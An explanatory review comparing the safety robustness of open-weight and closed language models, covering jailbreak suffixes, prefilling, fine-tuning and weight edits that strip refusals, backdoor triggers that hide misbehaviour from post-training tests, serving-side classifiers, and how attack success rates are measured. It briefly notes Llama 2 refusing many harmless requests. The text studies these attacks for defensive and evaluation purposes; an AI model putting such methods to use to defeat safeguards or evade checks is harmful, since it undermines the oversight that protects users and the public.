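# The gap in safety robustness between open-weight and closed language models

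## Open weights, closed services and how robustness is measured

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. These open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Closed models include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's main GPT line, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to refuse requests for help with tasks such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A model or service is robust to the extent that it resists users' attempts to get that help anyway.

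Open-weight models have a worse reputation for safety robustness than closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a research review written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models and that nobody can recall the weights after release. It also puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent capability benchmarks, so the difference in safeguards is between models with similar capabilities.

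It is less clear why closed services are harder to misuse. Their developers may have found better training methods, which other developers could use in open releases. Or they may have built protections around the model, which are not included in a copy of the weights.

(People often call open-weight models "open source". Mostly they aren't: the developer publishes the weights without the training code or data, and some licences, Llama's among them, restrict use.)

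### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful text as readily as any other. Refusal training changes this, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training shifts the weights towards highly rated ones. If raters prefer refusals to harmful requests, the model becomes likely to refuse them. Developers add adversarial training, in which they construct jailbreaks (prompts that get help the safeguards should prevent) and train the model to handle them properly. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures. The resulting protection is a model-level safeguard, which means it is stored in the weights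 and included in every copy of them.

Refusal training can leave a model's underlying abilities intact. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a "helpful-only" variant with reduced harmlessness training. In a simulation of social media, this variant received a median score of 23.5 out of 32 for running a campaign to suppress votes and 26 for running one to inflame social divisions. The fully trained model refused both tasks. Anyone who can undo the refusals can therefore use most of the model's abilities.

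Serving-side safeguards are applied by whoever hosts the model. The host can run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check inputs and outputs, and can also keep logs, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, illustrate this because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier fires, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic retains all traffic on both for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude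 Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the current pair in November, with the same arrangement. Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, someone who stole them could run the model without any of the classifiers.

Closed models can still lack filters. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.6, one of its earlier closed models, has no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests. Conversely, a company that rents out an open-weight model can add filters, but they apply only to that company's customers.

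### What remains at each level of access

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. Casper and colleagues (2024) set out the usual terms in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access is full access to weights and activations, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The borders are not firm, since Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box. A finer scale is more useful for counting safeguards.

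| Access | What the user controls | Model-level safeguards | Serving-side safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application | The messages | Intact | All that the host runs, including its own system prompt |
| API with system prompt | Also the standing instructions | Intact | Filters, monitoring, bans |
| API with prefilling or token probabilities | Also the answer's opening words, or a view of how likely each next word is | Present, but easier to get round | Filters, monitoring, bans |
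| Fine-tuning API | Also further training on the user's own data | Possibly weakened or gone in the user's version | Filters, monitoring, bans, any screening of the training data |
| Downloaded weights | Everything | Present until the user trains or edits them away | None, unless the user adds some |

In a chat application, the host puts its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. These instructions are absent when other software calls the model through an interface called an API. Their absence may make little difference. In Anthropic's long-conversation tests of election-related misuse, Opus 5 responded appropriately 91% of the time both through the bare API and in the company's chat application.

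The next level of access in the table, which adds prefilling and token probabilities, matters more. Prefilling lets the user write the first words of the model's answer, such as an agreement to help, which the model then continues. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) found that the model was still somewhat vulnerable to prefilling for non-catastrophic misuse, though less so than earlier Claude models. Token probabilities can show an attacker that a change of wording has made compliance more likely, even when the visible answer is still a refusal.

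A fine-tuning API lets users change a model's weights without downloading them. According to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, researchers compromised GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on only 15 harmful examples, or on 100 benign ones. The company hosting a model altered in this way can still filter its answers and close the user's account. When users run downloaded weights themselves, the developer can do neither, and it cannot make them install a fix.

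### What an attack success rate measures

Most evidence on robustness is reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of attack attempts, that obtain a harmful answer under a stated scoring rule. The choice between counting requests and counting attempts makes a large difference. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic used an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. The attacker planted instructions in material that the model read while coding, and had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, the attack success rate was 0.56% when measured by attempt and 32.5% when measured by scenario, because at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

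Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of a probability that is defined only for a given threat model: a criterion of success, a distribution of requests and the conditions under which the attacker works. Two ASRs are comparable when both accurately estimate the same probability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, likewise argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone, since changing the procedure or the scoring changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

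A high attack success rate is weak evidence of danger if many of the test prompts are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a well-known jailbreak evaluation, in which models had answered 31% to 52% of them without any attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven was borderline, and answering two was clearly permissible.

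Measured robustness also depends on the attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested two published attacks on two open-weight models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. GCG searches for a string of characters to append to the request. The other attack edits the model to remove the internal signal behind its refusals, a technique now widely known as abliteration. By a human count, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% to Llama-3. The edit's success rate was between 58 and 91 percentage points higher, depending on the model and on who did the scoring. The same models therefore look fairly safe when the attacker can change only the prompt, and very unsafe when the attacker can change the model itself. An attack can also be too strong to be informative. Kaur calculates that a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe systems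 alike provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

Wan and colleagues were mainly interested in the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. They applied eight automated judges to identical GCG outputs and got ASRs from 1.9% to 7.7%. On one judge's five-point scale, counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%. Two judges even disagreed about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier put Llama-2 at 4.4% and Llama-3 at 1.9%, a difference that did not survive correction for multiple comparisons; OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which did. Much of the second difference was plain error, because the tool had flagged refusals that happened to mention bombs or weapons. (The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point more than a ground truth.)

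This sort of error can create a gap between two equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. Suppose α is 50% for two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system, it reports 60%. If it has 76% and 16% on the other, it reports 46%. Nor is the worry hypothetical for comparisons between developers: earlier researchers had noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, and rarely did so with other models.

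### Counting the tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each of 100 independent tries has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to criticize a published comparison on a Llama 2 model, in which a new method scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The new method needed only one success among 392 sampled answers per request, while GCG had one answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also put the unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each and obtained at least one harmful answer for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that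 model, under a somewhat different judge.

Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks: 4.7% success after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. A likely reason for the difference is that success rates vary from case to case. If attacks never worked in half the cases and worked 9.4% of the time in the other half, the average would still be 4.7%, but the success rate would be 31% after ten attempts and could never exceed 50%. When cases vary and the attempts at each one are independent, applying the formula to the average rate always overestimates the success of repeated attempts. An attacker who learns from failures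 can do better than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore a rough guide, but it is enough to show that one model's success rate after a single attempt shouldn't be compared with another's after a hundred.

### Multiplying the model by the filter

A service with a filter gives harmful help only when two things go wrong together: the model complies and the filter misses it. In symbols,

P(service fails) = P(model complies) × P(filter misses, given that the model complied).

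In a hypothetical service, the model complies with 80% of attacked requests and the filter misses 5% of the harmful answers, so the service fails on 4% of attacked requests. If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, and someone runs the same model without the filter, the failure rate rises to 80%.

The condition in the second factor matters because a disguise that gets a request past the model's refusals, such as a cipher, may also get the answer past the filter. If the filter misses 25% of disguised answers, the invented service fails on 20% of such requests, regardless of its average failure rate on other requests.

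Serving-side safeguards can also limit k, the number of attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If the host bans the account after five attempts, that chance falls to 18%. Someone running the bare weights succeeds on the first attempt 80% of the time and can try as often as they like. A filter that doesn't limit attempts can fail to stop a persistent attacker. The Opus 4.5 card reports a test of hijacking during computer use in which safeguards on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cut single-attempt success from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, however, the attacker had succeeded in 85.7% of cases without safeguards and 92.9% with them. Safeguards did better in the coding test of Opus 5, where they reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13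 to 4.

Published comparisons do not always separate the two factors. On a later Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic tested Opus 5 without added safeguards but tested rival models through their public services, which may have had them. The probability that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Any filter in OpenAI's service would have made its figure lower than it would be for the model alone.

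### Two explanations and what they predict

An outside tester who measures a 4% failure rate can't tell whether it comes from the hypothetical service above or from one with no filter whose model complies with only 4% of requests. If both sets of weights were published, the first model would comply with 80% of attacked requests, while the second would stay at 4% until somebody retrained or edited it.

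Real progress on closed services has the same ambiguity. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the institute had broken every model it had tried, but that the time needed had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Davies attributed the increase more to targeted effort by companies than to smarter models, citing separate classifiers around the model and additional training for robustness.

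If training accounts for most of a closed model's robustness, the model should still resist jailbreaks when testers switch off its filters. Open-weight models trained by similar methods should be nearly as robust to the same prompts, and the gap should narrow as those methods spread. A developer's open and closed models should also be similarly robust, which would make the developer a better predictor of robustness than whether the weights are open.

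If filters on the serving side account for most of the gap, switching them off should sharply increase compliance with harmful requests. Better refusal training in open releases would leave most of the gap, whereas adding a comparable filter to a hosted open-weight model should close much of it for that host's users. Robustness should also be concentrated in the subjects that the classifiers cover. Davies found this pattern in one model, which took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. But developers can also aim refusal training at biology, so the pattern fits either explanation.

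Both explanations could be true, in different proportions for different developers and subjects. The training explanation, even if it holds, applies to attackers who send prompts. Davies saw much less progress against attackers who can manipulate the weights directly. For them, a low compliance rate at release describes only the model they start from, so the measure that matters is durability, meaning how much further training or editing a safeguard withstands before it fails.

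## 2023: Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 lose their refusals to the same attacks

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. The chat version, Llama 2-Chat, had a lot of refusal training for an open-weight model and at first looked at least as safe as its closed competitors. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's own test on 2,000 adversarial prompts, in which human reviewers found significantly fewer safety violations from Llama 2-Chat than from several other open models and from ChatGPT. By the end of the year, researchers had shown that jailbreaks found on open models often worked on closed ones too, and that a little fine-tuning removed the refusals of both Llama 2-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

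### Suffixes that carried over to closed models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, the automated search for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. Like prefilling, it relies on a model's tendency to go on helping once its answer has begun with an agreement. The search therefore looks for the suffix that makes an agreeing first phrase as likely as possible, which is the same as minimising

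−log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix).

There are too many possible suffixes to try them all, but someone with the weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates how much each small change to the suffix would raise or lower this quantity. The search tries the promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats. Someone who sees only a service's answers can't calculate the gradient, so a closed model is protected from the direct form of the attack.

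Zou and colleagues got round this by using two families of open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to search for suffixes that worked on many requests and several models at once. They then tried the suffixes on five closed models with 388 other harmful requests.

| Closed model | No attack | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
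| Claude 1 (Instant version) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The table is a poor ranking of the closed models' refusal training, even though their results differed enormously. The researchers sampled eight answers per prompt from PaLM 2 and counted any success, which gave it more chances to fail. GPT-3.5 was at a disadvantage because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, and earlier work on image recognition had found that attacks transfer much better between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues warned that the low rate for Claude 2 could be misleading for this reason, and proposed repeating the test with open models trained on answers from Claude or GPT-4.

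Claude's chat interface also had a filter that checked the request before the model answered, while its API did not. Zou and colleagues thought this filter might have lowered their success rate, and they seemed to get past it by disguising key terms in an earlier message. So the first comparison already mixed up the model with the safeguards around it.

### Why Llama 2-Chat resisted better than Vicuna

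When the researchers ran the search directly on one open model and tested the resulting suffix on 100 new requests, it succeeded on 98% with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2-Chat of the same size. The gap was much wider with an older, weaker search method, which succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 35% with Llama 2-Chat.

Both models were open, so the difference most likely comes from their training. Vicuna had learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes three further steps aimed at safety. Meta trained the model on demonstrations of safe answers to adversarial prompts. It then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a separate reward model for safety. Finally, it generated safer answers by starting the prompt with an instruction to be safe and responsible, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction.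 According to Gade and colleagues, Meta hired more than 350 people for the demonstrations alone.

Later work supports this explanation. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried adversarial suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Models trained by preference optimisation, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, were extremely hard to jailbreak this way and much more robust than models that had only been fine-tuned. In the journal version, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) report that suffixes made for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat did not reliably work even on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa. The matter isn't settled, since *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* found suffixes to be inherently transferable, even when the search used a single model and a single request.

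The 84% hasn't held up as a general figure for Llama 2-Chat either. GCG succeeded far less often in the test by Wan and colleagues described earlier, which used different scoring rules. Nobody can now repeat the experiment on the OpenAI versions in the table. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, gives shutdown dates of September 2024 for the GPT-3.5 version and March 2026 for the GPT-4 version.

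The early evidence suggests that robustness against attackers who can only write prompts comes largely from training, and that an open-weight model can have it. Within three months, evidence from fine-tuning changed the overall assessment of robustness.

### Ten examples for less than twenty cents

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on example conversations they uploaded, which made it possible to give an open and a closed model the same harmful training data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's API, and with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which they fine-tuned themselves.

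They tested each model before and after on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
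| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI. Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on them took five updates of the weights. None of the test requests had appeared in the training data, so the models were now answering harmful requests in general, using knowledge they already had, rather than repeating ten memorised answers. Qi and colleagues inferred that refusal training makes relatively superficial changes to a model.

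The closed model did worse in every row. Keeping the weights private therefore did not make GPT-3.5's refusals more durable against someone allowed to train it. The result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had weaker refusal training, because the attack training was probably not equally strong for both models. The researchers chose the training procedure for Llama, but OpenAI's system fixed nearly everything about GPT-3.5's except the data and the number of passes through it.

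The persona row matters most for screening because its ten examples contained no harmful requests or answers. They taught the model to adopt an identity defined by obedience and to answer harmless questions in that role, which then made it more likely to answer harmful ones too. Describing the same persona in a prompt to the original models did not overcome their refusals. The figures are the highest that each model reached over several lengths of training.

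Customers with no bad intentions can cause a milder version of the problem. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of ordinary instructions and answers that developers commonly use to make a model more helpful. Fine-tuning on either for a single pass made both models noticeably more harmful. Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations without deciding between them: the model may forget part of its earlier training, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. Safety declined more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other harmful requests, in both models and with every ordinary dataset they tried.

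It is hard to say how large the effect is in a given case. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) followed up with 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models, partly to test whether safety scores held steady after trivial changes, such as a different random seed. As its title indicates, the scores were inconsistent. The difference between 31.8% for Alpaca and 23.9% for Dolly therefore shouldn't carry much weight, but the rise from a few per cent to about a quarter or more is harder to dismiss.

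### Removing Llama 2's refusals for under $200

Qi and colleagues had attacked the smallest Llama 2-Chat. In the same month, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Shadow Alignment* that 100 malicious examples and one hour on a single graphics processor (GPU) were enough to subvert eight open models from five organisations. Two related teams then tried to remove the refusals from larger versions of Llama 2-Chat as completely and cheaply as they could.

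In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2-Chat model, the most capable open-weight model available when Meta released it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so one GPU can handle a model that would otherwise need many. With a budget under $200, including the generation of training examples, they cut refusals on 783 harmful requests from 95% to 0.6%. Adding 103 requests about copyright, a subject absent from the training data, raised the refusal rate to only 1.9%.

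The model was no less capable afterwards. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 62% to 63%, and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, from 82% to 83%.

Gade and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Lermen's, did much the same to the 13-billion-parameter model, also for less than $200. On AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' set of requests, the refusal rate fell from 99.03% to 2.11%, and to zero with three tries per request. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, a crude method, because an answer without a refusal can still be useless. For their own set of requests, they therefore hired people to judge the answers without telling them which model had written each one. The altered model complied 99.5% of the time in most categories and 90% of the time for hate speech. One evaluator rated its help as between moderately and very useful.

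They estimated that the computing time to train the original 13-billion-parameter model had cost about $553,000, at least 2,700 times as much as undoing its safety training. Meta had spent months working on the model's refusals, but that work barely affected the cost of removing them.

Both teams withheld their altered models, but this made little practical difference. Other developers had already published a version of Llama 2 that they had deliberately trained without guardrails, and it refused only 13% of the AdvBench requests. (Other attacks of 2023 left the weights alone and changed only how an open model picks each next word.)

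The cost has since fallen much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that standard methods removed the refusals of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that newer methods took 30 minutes. The 8-billion-parameter model took as little as one minute. Most users don't need to run the process themselves, because the changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can download and add to their own copy of the model.

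### What OpenAI could do that Meta could not

Qi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, and a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) made the same point. But OpenAI still had more control than Meta, which could not intervene when someone trained Llama 2 on a rented GPU. OpenAI could filter answers, close accounts, inspect the training data, add its own examples and test the finished model before releasing it to the customer.

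OpenAI screened fine-tuning data from the start, using its standard moderation tool and a second system built on GPT-4, according to the service's launch announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. Neither check stopped Qi and colleagues, who as far as they knew triggered no safeguard, even with 100 openly harmful examples.

Weak moderation tools were part of the problem. When the researchers ran OpenAI's public moderation tool on the 100 examples, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Their own GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so stricter screening was possible. It would not have solved the whole problem, because the judge rated the persona examples harmless, and an attacker could also look for ordinary data that happens to do a lot of damage.

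They tried two other measures on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

- **Adding safe examples.** A provider can mix refusals of harmful requests into the customer's data. Mixing 100 of these with 100 harmful examples reduced the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. That is a big improvement, but the original model was at 1.8%.
- **Testing the finished model.** An attacker can prepare for this by training the model to misbehave only when a secret trigger appears in the request. Such a model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on ordinary requests, low enough to look nearly normal, and 63.3% on requests with the trigger.

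Screening later improved, but it still had the limits these experiments suggested. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) found in November that fine-tuning on 340 examples could remove GPT-4's refusals with a success rate of up to 95%. A month later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reported that OpenAI's filter blocked openly harmful datasets for GPT-4, but that benign ones passed and still raised the model's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

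Providers then began to check the tuned model as well as the data. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, rejects a training job if the data contain harmful content above a set severity. It also tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI applies its safety checks to all fine-tuned models and can cut off an organisation's access after repeated violations, according to the *Safety checks* page of its developer documentation.

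Such tests also hinder legitimate customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that a model tuned on a dataset about planning data analysis had failed the safety evaluation, although an earlier model trained on the same data had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

More recently, *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) combined the two kinds of check. It describes an AI agent that examines the training data and the model before and after tuning, then gives the job a risk score before anyone can use the tuned model. The paper tested the agent against eight strong attacks, including some with harmless-looking data, and showed that it can detect harmful fine-tuning. Comparing the two models gives the agent evidence that a filter on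 the data alone would miss. Only someone who controls the training service can require such an audit.

A provider of a closed model can also stop offering the service, an option Meta does not have for Llama 2. According to OpenAI, the GPT-3.5 Turbo version that Qi and colleagues attacked shut down in September 2024. In May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. Existing customers will be unable to start new jobs after January 6, 2027, but models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so the decision may be unrelated to misuse.

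## 2024: shared benchmarks rank model families

In 2023 each team tested its attacks on its own choice of requests and scored them by its own rules. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier work. Under the older scoring rules, letting a model write longer or shorter answers could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. In February 2024 they released a common test, *HarmBench*, and ran it on 33 models and defences, 24 of them open and nine closed.

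### How HarmBench works

HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with an image. Of the 400 text requests, 200 are standard, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 100 are "contextual", meaning they include supporting material, such as a profile of a voter to mislead. The contextual requests are closer to what an attacker would need a model for. One of the researchers searched Google for ten minutes per request and could satisfy half of a sample from AdvBench, the 2023 set, but none of the contextual requests. Models also complied with the contextual requests more often. When asked directly, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 complied with 52% of them and 10% of the standard ones.

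The simplest of the 18 attack methods is to make the request directly. Others include GCG, the suffix search from 2023, and jailbreak templates shared online. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target model's answers.

HarmBench scores answers with a Llama 2 model trained as a judge. The researchers had GPT-4 and the Llama 2 model classify the same answers, then trained the Llama 2 model on the cases where the two disagreed. They ran this process 15 times. The finished judge agreed with people on 93% of a hand-labelled set, compared with 88% for the best earlier judge. It counts an answer as a success if the tested model clearly tries to do the harmful task, even if, say, the code has bugs. For copyright requests, however, the model has to reproduce the actual text. HarmBench therefore mostly measures whether a model is willing to help, so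 a weak model doesn't look safe just because it is incompetent.

### Open and closed models in the ranking

The benchmark tested closed models with only the eight text attacks that work without access to the target's internals. The table averages the results of those eight attacks for every model, using the 320 text requests in the benchmark's test set.

| Models | Weights | Filter around the model | Average ASR |
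|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 and 2.1 | Closed | Yes | 2% |
| Claude 1 | Closed | Yes | 6% |
| Llama 2-Chat (three sizes) | Open | No | 6–10% |
| Gemini Pro | Closed | Yes | 23% |
| GPT-4 (two versions) | Closed | None known | 24–29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (two versions) | Closed | None known | 30–36% |
| Qwen Chat (three sizes) | Open | No | 33–36% |
| Vicuna (two sizes) | Open | No | 41–42% |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral | Open | No | 52–54% |

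Llama 2-Chat resisted the attacks far better than GPT-4 did, and Qwen did about as well as GPT-3.5, so openness doesn't explain this order. The worst models were open, but open models also varied more than closed ones.

The researchers optimised the transferred GCG suffixes on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and the transferred TAP prompts on GPT-4, which biased these attacks towards those models. Leaving out the attack optimised on each model lowers the average attack success rate to 5–8% for Llama 2 and 19–25% for GPT-4, so this bias doesn't account for the difference.

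Claude's first place is harder to interpret because Anthropic's and Google's APIs had filters that the researchers couldn't switch off, so the scores for Claude and Gemini reflect both the models and the filters. As far as the researchers knew, OpenAI's API had no such filters. The cleanest comparison of an open model with a closed one is therefore between Llama 2 and GPT-4, and Llama 2 ranked higher.

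Llama 2's advantage held only against attackers who don't use its weights. GCG run directly on Llama 2 succeeded on 30–39% of requests, compared with 17–22% for the transferred suffixes. Attackers can't run GCG directly on GPT-4 because its weights aren't public.

### Training mattered more than size

Earlier research had suggested that larger models are harder to attack. Mazeika and colleagues found no such relationship within six model families, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, attacks succeeded an average of 6%, 8% and 10% of the time against the three Llama 2 models, and 33%, 33% and 36% against the Qwen models. The largest models did clearly worse only on copyright, probably because small models can't recite the texts.

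The differences between families were much larger, and comparing Llama 2 with Vicuna gives the best evidence that they come from training. The Vicuna versions in this test started from Llama 2's pretrained weights, so they differ from Llama 2-Chat only in their later training. At the same two sizes, Vicuna's average ASR was five to six times as high. Mistral's models, at the bottom of the table, had no specific safety training. When simply asked, Mistral 7B complied with 46% of requests, while no Llama 2 model exceeded about 3%.

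Mazeika and colleagues also tried to make an open model more robust. Their adversarial training method, R2D2, keeps a pool of GCG suffixes, updates them against the model as it changes, and trains the model to answer them with a refusal instead of an agreeing opening. They applied it to the Mistral 7B base model for 16 hours on eight GPUs and compared the result with Zephyr, which has the same base and similar training but no safety component.

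| Attack | Zephyr | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69% | 6% |
| PAIR | 59% | 48% |
| TAP | 68% | 62% |
| Templates shared online | 67% | 14% |
| Simply asking | 68% | 15% |

The new model was much more robust than Llama 2 against GCG. It also improved a lot against shared templates and plain requests. The gains against PAIR and TAP were modest, which Mazeika and colleagues link to these attacks being so different from GCG. The model lost fairly little general ability, scoring 6.0 on a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

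So at this stage, training explained most of the measurable variation in robustness. A small research team could also reproduce much of the benefit on an open model, although the PAIR and TAP attacks still succeeded about half the time or more.

### Was Llama 2 robust or just unhelpful?

A model that refused everything would have a perfect score on HarmBench, which contains no harmless requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by pairing each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity, and the harmless one is about businesses that have misused donations.

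The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Some of Llama 2's low ASR must have come from refusing requests because their topics seemed suspicious, though it's hard to say how much. The model did distinguish between the two sets to some extent, since it refused nearly all the harmful requests when asked directly. Chao and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the "harmless" requests are borderline, and all of them are on sensitive topics, so the 60% isn't an estimate for everyday use. They did not report the same test for GPT-4 or Claude, so it's unclear whether Llama 2 would still have a lower ASR than GPT-4 if both models refused harmless requests equally often.

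Over-refusal also gave Llama 2 little protection against a well-designed attack. JailbreakBench includes an adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the target model. It combines a handwritten template with a random search guided by token probabilities.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular template from the web | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
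| GCG (transferred for the GPT models) | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Adaptive template and search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Llama 2 looks like the safest of the four against the first three attacks, but it is about as weak as Vicuna against the last. HarmBench therefore ranks models by their resistance to a fixed set of attacks, and we can't infer from a model's rank how it would do against someone who studied that model in particular.

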